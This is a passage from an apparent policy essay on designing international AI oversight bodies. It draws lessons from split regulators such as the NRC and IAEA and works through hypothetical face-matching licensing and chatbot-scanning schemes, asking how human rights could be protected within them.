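The EU is the most debatable case. One could argue that rights rank higher there than the table suggests, since the first parts of the Act to apply, in February 2025, included the bans on social scoring and on reading workers' emotions. The later delay, the code's four risks and the Office's promotional work are evidence against this. The Office's first fines will be better evidence, especially if one concerns a model that discriminates but meets every safety standard.

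## One AI body or several: the record of separating functions

The EU's AI Office has to promote European AI as well as regulate it, and a future international agency could easily have a similar mix of duties. Its founders could put promotion, safety, security and human rights in one institution or divide them among several. Governments have faced a smaller version of this choice at home, usually after a disaster, and have often split the regulator.

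### Three regulators that governments split

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained for years that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. As Carrigan recounts, Congress split the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over development.

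Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny reported in October 1979 that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. This is not very surprising, since the NRC started with the regulatory staff of the old Atomic Energy Commission. American nuclear power had no comparable accident in the next four decades, but the shock of Three Mile Island probably contributed more to that than the split did.

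The NRC has also regained some of the objective of promoting nuclear energy that Congress took away in 1974, though the agencies remain separate. A 2024 law required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

The Minerals Management Service sold offshore drilling leases, regulated the drilling and collected the revenue. A few weeks after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the Interior Department announced that it would break up the agency. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said its three missions conflicted, and President Obama complained of a "scandalously close relationship" between the agency and oil companies. The department moved revenue collection to a new office in October 2010 and, a year later, put leasing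 and safety enforcement in separate bureaus.

The evidence on the safety bureau's performance is discouraging. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in investigating incidents and enforcing its rules. The United States has not had another offshore spill of that size, but such spills are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that the bureau is effective.

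Carrigan doubts that the structure caused the disaster. He points out that theories about confused goals do not explain why an agency with conflicting goals would neglect safety instead of drilling. One answer, from the multitask model, is that revenue is easier to count than accidents prevented, but Carrigan gives more weight to political pressure. According to a review of his later book by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress almost abolished the agency a little over a decade after creating it. A 1995 law then encouraged drilling in deep water, and the growing revenue helped secure the agency's future.

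Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011, critics blamed this arrangement for the agency's closeness to the industry. The government first planned to move nuclear safety to the environment ministry, but instead created a more independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012 under five commissioners. The law generally stops its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, in order to weaken old loyalties.

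The new authority has ruled against plant operators. In 2021 it barred Tokyo Electric, Fukushima's owner, from running another large plant because of security failures, and kept the ban in place for more than two and a half years. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie underneath. But in 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating lives into a law that the economy ministry administers. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the change.

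Japan offers the best evidence that separation can help. But it also adopted stricter standards and lost much of its trust in the industry, so nobody can tell how the old agency would have behaved under the same conditions. All three cases have this problem, because each government split its regulator just after a disaster that had changed much else.

### A protective agency on its own

The 2008 financial crisis led to a reorganisation that is closer to the question of human rights, because it concerned a neglected duty to protect people. Several American bank regulators were supposed to protect consumers but had concentrated on their main jobs, so in 2010 Congress moved the task to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve, which argued that contact with banks gave it information it needed for monetary policy. It also created a vice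 chair at the Federal Reserve to give supervision more weight there.

The bureau had a single purpose and drew its money from the Federal Reserve, so it did not need a yearly budget from Congress. But its opponents could attack it without endangering anything else they valued. Congress struck down its rule on arbitration in 2017. In February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, told staff to stop nearly all work, and that July Congress cut the most it could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. Critics objected that it had too much power and too little supervision, and some would have opposed the same rules from any agency. Still, a government that wants less consumer protection can close a consumer bureau much more easily than a central bank.

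### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has promoted nuclear technology and inspected its use since 1957. Under Article II of its Statute, the agency is to increase the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance serves no military purpose.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's combination of promoting nuclear technology and inspecting its use was part of a bargain. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, when many countries wanted reactors and medical isotopes but few could produce them. Countries would get help in exchange for accepting inspections of what they received. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended the bargain. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections of all their nuclear material, and the treaty recognises their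 right to peaceful nuclear technology. An agency that only inspected would have had much less to offer them.

Inside the IAEA, the safeguards department carries out inspections, funded mainly by members' compulsory dues. A separate department manages technical aid, funded mostly by voluntary contributions. Both answer to the same Director General and Board of Governors. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, note that the board reserves seats for the ten countries it judges most advanced in nuclear technology.

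The most serious inspection failure had little to do with the agency's promotional work. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they checked the sites it had declared. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement giving inspectors wider access, but governments can choose whether to sign it.

The two functions did come into conflict over Syria. In November 2008 the board approved aid for a study of a possible nuclear power plant there while inspectors were investigating whether Syria had secretly built a reactor. The United States and some of its allies objected, but many developing countries regarded aid as a right that members should not lose over an unproven suspicion. Their point about due process was fair, but approving the aid also meant that the agency was helping a country it suspected of deceiving it.

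Aid has also given the agency some influence. In 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the board suspended 22 of 55 aid projects involving the country. Iran kept enriching uranium, so losing the aid was evidently not enough to stop it. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The agency would have faced this war even if it had no promotional role.

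Keeping the functions together therefore looks workable, provided that inspectors have their own department and reliable funding. Nuclear inspectors also have unusually clear measures. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it can weigh how much a country has. Nobody can measure discrimination or unlawful surveillance this way, so the safeguards department's success is weaker evidence that a rights department would do well in the same position.

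Human rights are not among the IAEA's stated aims. Article III of its Statute requires it to act in accordance with the purposes of the United Nations, which gives rights the same indirect place they have in China's new AI organisation. The article also forbids the agency to make its aid subject to political conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. An official who wanted to deny a project to a government that tortures prisoners would face much the same argument as at the World Bank. People harmed by a project the agency supports have no complaint body.

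### Proposals for international AI agencies

The IAEA is a common model for AI oversight, but few detailed proposals copy it completely. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, divided the work among four possible bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023).

| Proposed body | Existing models | Task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
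| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate science panel | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | Little research to rely on, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | The IAEA and the UN's aviation agency | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | Keeping up with the technology and persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | The vaccine alliance Gavi and the IAEA's fuel bank | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
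| AI Safety Project | The physics laboratory CERN | Do safety research on a large scale | Getting access to companies' models |

Ho and colleagues are most concerned about the conflict between sharing AI and keeping it from people who would misuse it. They suggest that the Collaborative could exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that accept the safety rules. Access would then be a reward for compliance, as it was in the nuclear bargain. But a government could meet every safety standard and still use the shared system to track its critics. Ho and colleagues list privacy and bias among the issues for domestic rules, and mention human rights only when they name the Council of Europe's convention.

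Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal on civil aviation instead. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground a plane, but the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short. An International AI Organization would likewise certify countries. Members would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified countries and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. Some states are believed to have learned such secrets through the IAEA.

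This proposal has more room for rights. Trager and colleagues think such a system could address harms ranging from biased algorithms to threats to public safety, and they want civil society on the board. They leave open whether the same organisation or another should distribute the benefits of AI. But the proposal does not cover military and intelligence systems, and a person with a complaint would depend on a national regulator. If that regulator belongs to the government the person is complaining about, the international certificate may make things worse by giving the impression that someone has already checked.

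The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI considered an international agency in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It did not recommend creating one yet, but accepted that greater risks might one day justify an agency that could monitor and enforce rules. It preferred lighter institutions, including the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the General Assembly has since created, a fund for poorer countries and a small coordinating office. It wanted AI governance to rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. Of these three proposals, this one gives human rights the clearest place, but its institutions would have the least power to enforce them.

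Later work has mostly continued to divide the functions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional safety treaty and notes that the organisation Trager and colleagues proposed could be part of the UN, a separate intergovernmental body or a non-governmental one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Haydn Belfield's plan for four linked institutions: national rules based on computing power, an agency modelled on the IAEA, an agreement on chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership to develop advanced AI. The paper warns that such plans depend on monitoring technology that is not yet good enough.

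*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the more basic objection that governments do not agree on the risks of AI as they did on the risks of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) discusses the aviation and shipping agencies but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

### The argument over centralisation

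Some writers have favoured a single strong organisation. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed one that would begin as a forum for debate and gradually acquire powers to make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) used the history of other treaties to test the case for centralisation and found good arguments on both sides.

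A central body can stop different institutions from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase these down under the protocol until 2016. A single body also saves money for poorer countries and campaign groups, which cannot send people to every meeting.

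But a central body is slow to create and hard to correct. Companies can concentrate their lobbying on it, and a bad design may block better ones for years. Its main objective can also affect other institutions. Cihon and colleagues cite evidence that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the WTO. An AI safety agency with similar authority might discourage human rights bodies from making demands it had not approved.

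Biber also points out a practical problem with splitting. If separate agencies ran logging, mining and recreation on the same land, they would constantly interfere with one another. A new agency would have to coordinate them, and it would face the original conflict between those uses.

### One disputed licence under two designs

Suppose a company seeks an international licence for a model that analyses images. The model can find tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and a country with few radiologists wants it for rural clinics. It can also match faces, and the same country's interior ministry wants it for cameras in railway stations. The model passes all the tests that check whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

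When the model matches faces, however, it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 people from the country's majority as wanted suspects and 1 in 100 people from an ethnic minority. If 50,000 passengers use a station each day and 5,000 belong to the minority, the cameras produce 45 false alarms about the majority and 50 about the minority, so a tenth of the passengers account for more than half of the false alarms. A sensible licence would let the clinics have the model but require the company to disable face matching.

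In the single agency, the licensing, benefits and rights departments report to one director. The rights staff can examine the model alongside the safety engineers and read the country's request to the benefits department, which may be the only document that mentions the railway cameras. If they persuade the director, the agency can put the restriction in both the licence and the agreement to supply the clinics.

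The rights staff may never see the file, though. An official who screens applications could classify this one as a health project, much as UNDP's staff assumed that a conservation project would benefit the Baka and not harm them. If the rights staff do object, the director may reduce their objection to a sentence in a memo that recommends approval, and outsiders may never learn that anyone objected. The benefits department has a reason to want the licence approved because it has promised to reach 2,000 clinics by the end of the year. So do the safety engineers, who need to inspect a data centre in the importing country.

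With three agencies, the rights agency has its own director and can publish its finding about the false alarms without edits from the licensing agency. If the licensing agency approves face matching anyway, journalists, courts and other governments have a public record of the override that they can use.

But the rights agency needs access to the model before it can review it, and the company's confidentiality agreement may cover only the licensing agency. Suppose that the rights agency needs twelve weeks for its review and the licensing agency must decide in eight. The licensing agency approves the model on safety grounds and leaves face matching to the rights agency. The benefits agency takes the licence as proof that the model is acceptable and delivers it. Four weeks later the rights agency publishes an excellent report, but the cameras are already running. The minority's rights were overlooked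 even though each agency did its job and none decided to ignore them.

The minority's representatives would also have to follow three procedures, while the company could afford lawyers for each. The founders might create a council to settle disputes between the agencies, but its members would be the same governments that wanted the clinics supplied or the data centre inspected. Those governments could also cut the rights agency's budget without losing any safety inspections.

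The example suggests moving the benefits programme out of the licensing agency before moving rights review. Staff who deliver models to clinics can do most of their work once they have the licence and its conditions. Rights reviewers need the model, the test results and the customer's plans before the licensing decision, so working in a separate organisation would hinder them more. Moving the benefits programme out would also free the agency from targets that reward it for approving models quickly.

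The main drawback is that poorer countries may not join an agency that offers them only inspections. A treaty could address this by opening the benefits programme to countries that accept licensing, as Ho and colleagues suggest for their Collaborative. The rights reviewers would still work for a director whose main job was safety.

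## Checks that could protect rights inside an AI oversight body

Rights reviewers who work for a director with a safety mission need some way to make the director listen. Biber compares two ways American law lets one agency influence another's decisions, by commenting on them or by blocking them. The founders of an AI oversight body would also have to choose whether its rights reviewers can comment on decisions or block them.

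### Commenting and blocking

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses hydroelectric dams, and for a long time it mainly wanted to license them quickly. In 1986 Congress told it to take comments from fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. A statistical study by J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, on which Biber relies, found that the commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licences as the wildlife agencies took part more often.

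Letting other agencies comment requires few resources and leaves one agency responsible for the decision. But that agency can ignore the comments, and Biber suspects it will do so more often when the stakes are high. Agencies also tend to avoid criticising each other in public if they expect little to come of it. Canada's Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and chatbots, would for example require a new Digital Safety Commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner or the federal police before making certain rules, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34*. The Privacy Commissioner could object to a rule but could not stop it through consultation alone.

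Biber's first example of blocking is the White House budget office. Since the early 1980s, presidents have required agencies to send it their draft regulations so it can check whether the benefits justify the costs. Under Reagan and the first President Bush, it had no formal veto, but it could delay a rule with repeated comments, and it controlled the agencies' budget requests. In August 1983, its officials could not name one rule that an agency had issued over their disapproval. Agencies began hiring their own economists to prepare for the review.

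This worked because the president cared about it. The Council on Environmental Quality, another White House office, was supposed to improve the whole government's environmental record but achieved far less without that backing. The budget office also usually spared rules that removed regulation, and critics concluded that it wanted fewer regulations rather than more efficient ones.

The Endangered Species Act relies on the public instead. An agency that plans a project must ask the Fish and Wildlife Service whether it would jeopardise a protected species. The agency is formally free to disregard the answer, but then almost anyone can sue. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a fish, although the dam was nearly finished and had cost more than $110 million. Lawsuits over the spotted owl later forced the Forest Service to cut logging sharply, after the agency's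 own wildlife goal had failed for years to bring that about. The first of those suits had to force the Fish and Wildlife Service to list the owl, because political appointees had overruled the Service's biologists.

Such victories are rare. A 1992 study counted more than 73,000 consultations over five years, about 130 findings of jeopardy and 18 cancelled projects. Some agencies may have changed their plans early, but Biber thinks political pressure usually kept the Service to marginal changes. Giving vetoes to several agencies can also stall a decision. When the Port of Oakland wanted to expand, several agencies with narrow goals could each block it, and years of reviews and lawsuits failed to settle whether and how it could dredge San Francisco Bay.

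Biber finds that blocking is most effective when people outside the government can enforce it, but litigation costs are also highest then. People usually cannot sue an international organisation, so the founders of an AI oversight body would have to give outsiders another way to enforce blocking.

### A plan to scan conversations

Suppose an international AI body wants to stop people from using chatbots to make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to scan every conversation and have staff review the suspicious ones. The developers must then give the body the names of users whom the staff still suspect. The body passes these names to the member states where the users live, including some that jail their critics.

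This scheme is invented. Haydn Belfield's plan for an international AI agency, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would eventually let inspectors into data centres to test compliance with AI standards, which is very different from reading users' messages. But companies already do something similar on their own. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes OpenAI as saying that its reviewers may go to the police over an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes an arrest in September 2026 that followed a report from Anthropic's reviewers.

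People can die when a possible threat goes unreported. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia whose messages referred to gun violence. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that employees discussed telling the police and decided against it. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Nobody can know whether a warning would have prevented the killings.

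Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, accepts that reporting the user would have been better in hindsight, but opposes a law that would make companies report more. The same standard would presumably extend to e-mails and stored documents, and too low a threshold could expose harmless users to police investigations. He would rather make companies disclose how they decide. Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* indicates that the bill would not generally require companies to search for harmful content, though regulations could require technology that blocks uploads of child sexual abuse material.

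Suppose one flagged user is a journalist who asked a chatbot about the symptoms of nerve agent poisoning because she suspects her country's police used such an agent on protesters. Three of her rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights are at risk. The scan intrudes on every user's privacy, including hers. She may stop asking such questions, which restricts her freedom of expression. If her government prosecutes her, the case may depend on a software score she cannot examine, so she may not get a fair trial.

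The rights to privacy and expression can be limited. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights declined to prohibit the bulk interception of communications, but it required independent authorisation at the start and independent review afterwards. Canadian regulators applied a similar test when they investigated how OpenAI uses personal information. Mondaq's *OpenAI Investigation Highlights The Need For Privacy Law Reform In Canada* summarises the test as whether the use is necessary, effective and proportionate.

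Whether the scheme is proportionate depends partly on its error rate. Suppose it covers 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning an attack in a given year. The scanner catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then clear 95 per cent of the false alarms, but mistakenly clear five of the 45 planners. A fifth of the people still flagged live in states that punish dissent.

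| Stage | People planning an attack | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | About 500 million |
| Users the scanner flags | 45 | 5,000 |
| Names that remain after human review | 40 | 250 |
| Remaining names in states that punish dissent | 8 | 50 |

Even with such an accurate scanner, only about one name in seven belongs to a real planner. The body could add six checks to the scheme, inferred from the cases in the earlier sections. None of the writers on AI cited here proposes them as a set.

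### A ranking rule in the founding treaty

To settle the journalist's case, a human rights clause has to name the act it forbids. It could prohibit the body from identifying anyone to a state where there is a real risk that the authorities will torture them or punish them for peaceful political speech. A clause that simply put human rights first would not be enough, because officials who wanted to send her name could invoke the right to life of everyone a nerve agent might kill.

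This would work like the minimum standards that Biber describes, which require an agency to meet a certain level of the neglected goal and leave it free to pursue its main work once it has. The Tellico Dam case is the best precedent, since the Supreme Court enforced the rule even though doing so was extremely expensive. Congress then exempted the dam by adding a clause to a spending law, but amending a treaty is usually harder than that.

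The rule would more likely fail through interpretation. The World Bank's lawyers changed their reading of "political" although the text stayed the same, and an AI body's lawyers could do the same with "real risk". Lee (2019), a law professor, warns that telling an agency to put its core mission first encourages selective attention. A list of forbidden acts could have a similar effect if staff assumed they could do anything not on the list, such as keeping the journalist's messages for ten years.

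### A rights office that can suspend transfers

Someone has to apply the rule before the oversight body shares a name with outsiders. A rights office could read each file and suspend the transfer if it saw a real risk. In the journalist's case, it would probably notice her profession and country, which a reviewer looking for weapons might not consider.

The UN Ombudsperson for the terrorism list offers a useful model because a recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless governments block it. An AI body could likewise let each suspension stand unless its governing body voted to lift it and published the reasons.

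The office can also use its control over the transfer to obtain information. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge case, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A company is entitled to seek a review, but the investigator may have to wait for the court. A rights office that could withhold approval until it had the full file would be in a stronger position, because a delay would hold up the scheme rather than the investigation.

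The office could still become as timid as the Fish and Wildlife Service, especially if the director can dismiss its head. It could also be overworked. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1 user in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, about 25,000 innocent people would still be flagged after human review. The office would have to read roughly 100 files every working day, and would soon approve them without much thought.

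### Published measures of the effect on rights

The body would naturally count the names it sent and the arrests that followed. If the journalist's government convicted her of planning an attack, her case would appear in those statistics as a success, just as drug arrests in Iran did in UNODC's.

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) calls for a fundamental rights impact assessment before anyone deploys a high-risk AI system. Governments sometimes do this for laws, as Canada's justice department did in its statement on Bill C-34 and the country's Charter of Rights (*Bill C-34*, 2026). An assessment would make the AI body estimate its false alarms before the scan began, but could not show what interior ministries later did with the names. To show that, the body would have to publish yearly figures for each state on how many names it sent, how many people the state charged and how many flags turned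 out to be wrong.

A report's usefulness depends on which figures it includes. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police, but does not count the cases that Anthropic itself refers to the police. The figure therefore does not show how many users the company reported.

Missed cases are even harder to count. Wrigley and Hanson find in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that language models often recognise explicit statements about self-harm but frequently miss subtle ones. Weapons are a different subject, but someone building one has a strong reason to avoid explicit statements. The published figures would also depend on governments that may lie or not reply, as Iran's secrecy about its executions shows.

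### Complaints from the people affected

The journalist cannot complain about a transfer that nobody has told her about. Notifying her in advance would protect her best, but advance notice would also warn real attackers. A workable compromise is to notify people after a fixed period unless the rights office agrees to a delay, and to let relatives or campaign groups complain on behalf of people in prison. Under the Aarhus Convention, people who are not victims can already complain.

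A single complaint can expose a problem that affects millions of people. Mondaq's *Actionable Privacy Practice Takeaways From The Joint Investigation Of OpenAI* describes one that Canada's Privacy Commissioner received in April 2023. It led four regulators to jointly investigate how OpenAI collected and used personal information for ChatGPT, and they published their findings in May 2026. Three years may be an acceptable wait in a dispute over training data, but a journalist could spend that time in prison.

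Bill C-34 would provide another route. According to Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms*, the new commission could decide complaints from the public and also issue guidance on when companies should contact the police. A person wrongly reported by a company might therefore have to complain to the same commission whose guidance the company had followed. An AI body should avoid this by sending complaints to people who did not design the scan. Even then, the complaint body would have the power only to delete the journalist's file and tell her government that the flag was wrong, not to release her.

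### Core funding without earmarks

A government might offer the body $30 million for scanning and ask for an annual count of names. If the scanning department then hired 100 people while the rights office stayed at six, the rights office would no longer have enough staff to read the files, even though nobody had voted to weaken it.

Donors earmark almost all of UNODC's funding. The IAEA is a better model because it pays for most of its inspections from compulsory dues. An AI body could also fund its rights office from compulsory dues, and add a charge to every earmarked grant so that a donor who paid for more scanning also paid for more review.

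Compulsory dues can be unreliable because a large member can pay late or not at all. Core funding also doesn't change the majority's priorities. If most governments prefer scanning to review, they can spend the unearmarked money on scanning too.

### A condition for ending cooperation

UNODC's guidance on freezing support set no deadline, and Frontex's director decides when the agency's duty to leave an operation applies. An AI oversight body would need a condition for withdrawing that does not depend on its director's judgment.

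One version of such a check would stop transfers of information to a state within 30 days if it prosecuted anyone for political speech using information from the body. The body might never be able to prove that, so transfers should also stop if the state refused to account for a person whose name it had received. For example, they would stop if a journalist whose name had been passed to her government disappeared and the government did not answer questions about her.

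The condition should stop only the transfer of names. Safety inspections could continue, just as UNODC's guidance allowed methadone programmes to continue after police aid stopped. In the example, a ban on transfers to all states that punish dissent would protect 50 innocent people a year but also withhold the names of eight real planners.

Other members would have to promise not to pass names to a state under a ban. But that state could still order a developer with offices on its territory to hand over the conversations directly.

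### Would the major powers join?

The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and China has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A body that included neither country would not cover most of the companies that build the most capable models. China's AI organisation attracted 37 signatories without setting membership conditions, which suggests that many governments would prefer a body with fewer requirements.

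The founders could make the checks a condition of receiving names instead of a condition of membership. A government could then join and accept inspections, but would receive no names until it accepted the checks. It might well resent this and decline to join.

Without the checks, the body could also lose members. In 2020 the European Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. A scheme that sent Europeans' names to governments with far weaker courts would be open to a similar challenge. If no version satisfied both groups, the founders could drop the scan and agree only to test whether models help people make weapons. They would lose some warnings but might gain many more members.

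### Acting in an emergency

A two-week review is too slow when an attack is expected tomorrow. In ordinary cases, the remedy for slow review is a deadline. For example, President Clinton's order on regulatory review set time limits for the budget office and let agencies take disputes to the vice president or president.

In urgent cases the director could have the power to send a name immediately, provided that the rights office received the file the same day and decided within a week whether the transfer was justified. Under a comparable rule in American intelligence law, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance without a court order but must apply for one within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence.

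Later review works less well for names, because it cannot undo their disclosure to a ministry. The emergency power should therefore not cover states to which transfers have already stopped. In those cases, the developer could still close the suspect's account, and the body could warn the city at risk without identifying the suspect.

Emergency powers also tend to last. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times and then moved several of the powers into ordinary law. By contrast, the Endangered Species Act's exemption committee granted only two exemptions in almost thirty years, but its procedure was far too cumbersome for a crisis. The AI body's emergency power should be easy to use once and hard to renew, with a new vote for every extension.

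### Catastrophe and the right to life

The most serious objection is that preventing mass death is itself human rights work. If one of the eight planners in repressive states would have killed 1,000 people, refusing to send that person's name could do far more harm than it prevented.

This argument has some support in human rights law. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the police must take reasonable steps when they know, or should know, of a real and immediate threat to someone's life. But it added that they must still respect due process and other rights. The duty to protect life does not authorise every measure that might help.

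Even if the developer withholds the eight names, it can still refuse to help these people and close their accounts. Some of them probably lack the materials or skill to build a weapon. The more capable ones can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no developer sees the conversation. If users expect chatbots to report them to the interior ministry, more of them will switch to such models, so the scan may catch fewer attackers than assumed in the table. Nobody has good data on this, which is a reason to try the scan on a small scale before making it permanent.

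A case could still arise in which someone is days away from releasing a pathogen and only the police of an abusive state can reach them. The ranking rule suggested above would forbid giving the police that person's name if there were a real risk of torture. The founders could keep the rule absolute and accept the danger to everyone else, or they could allow an exception that required the director to sign a written decision and inform the governing body the same day. An exception might save many lives, but other governments would soon learn to describe their own critics as imminent threats.
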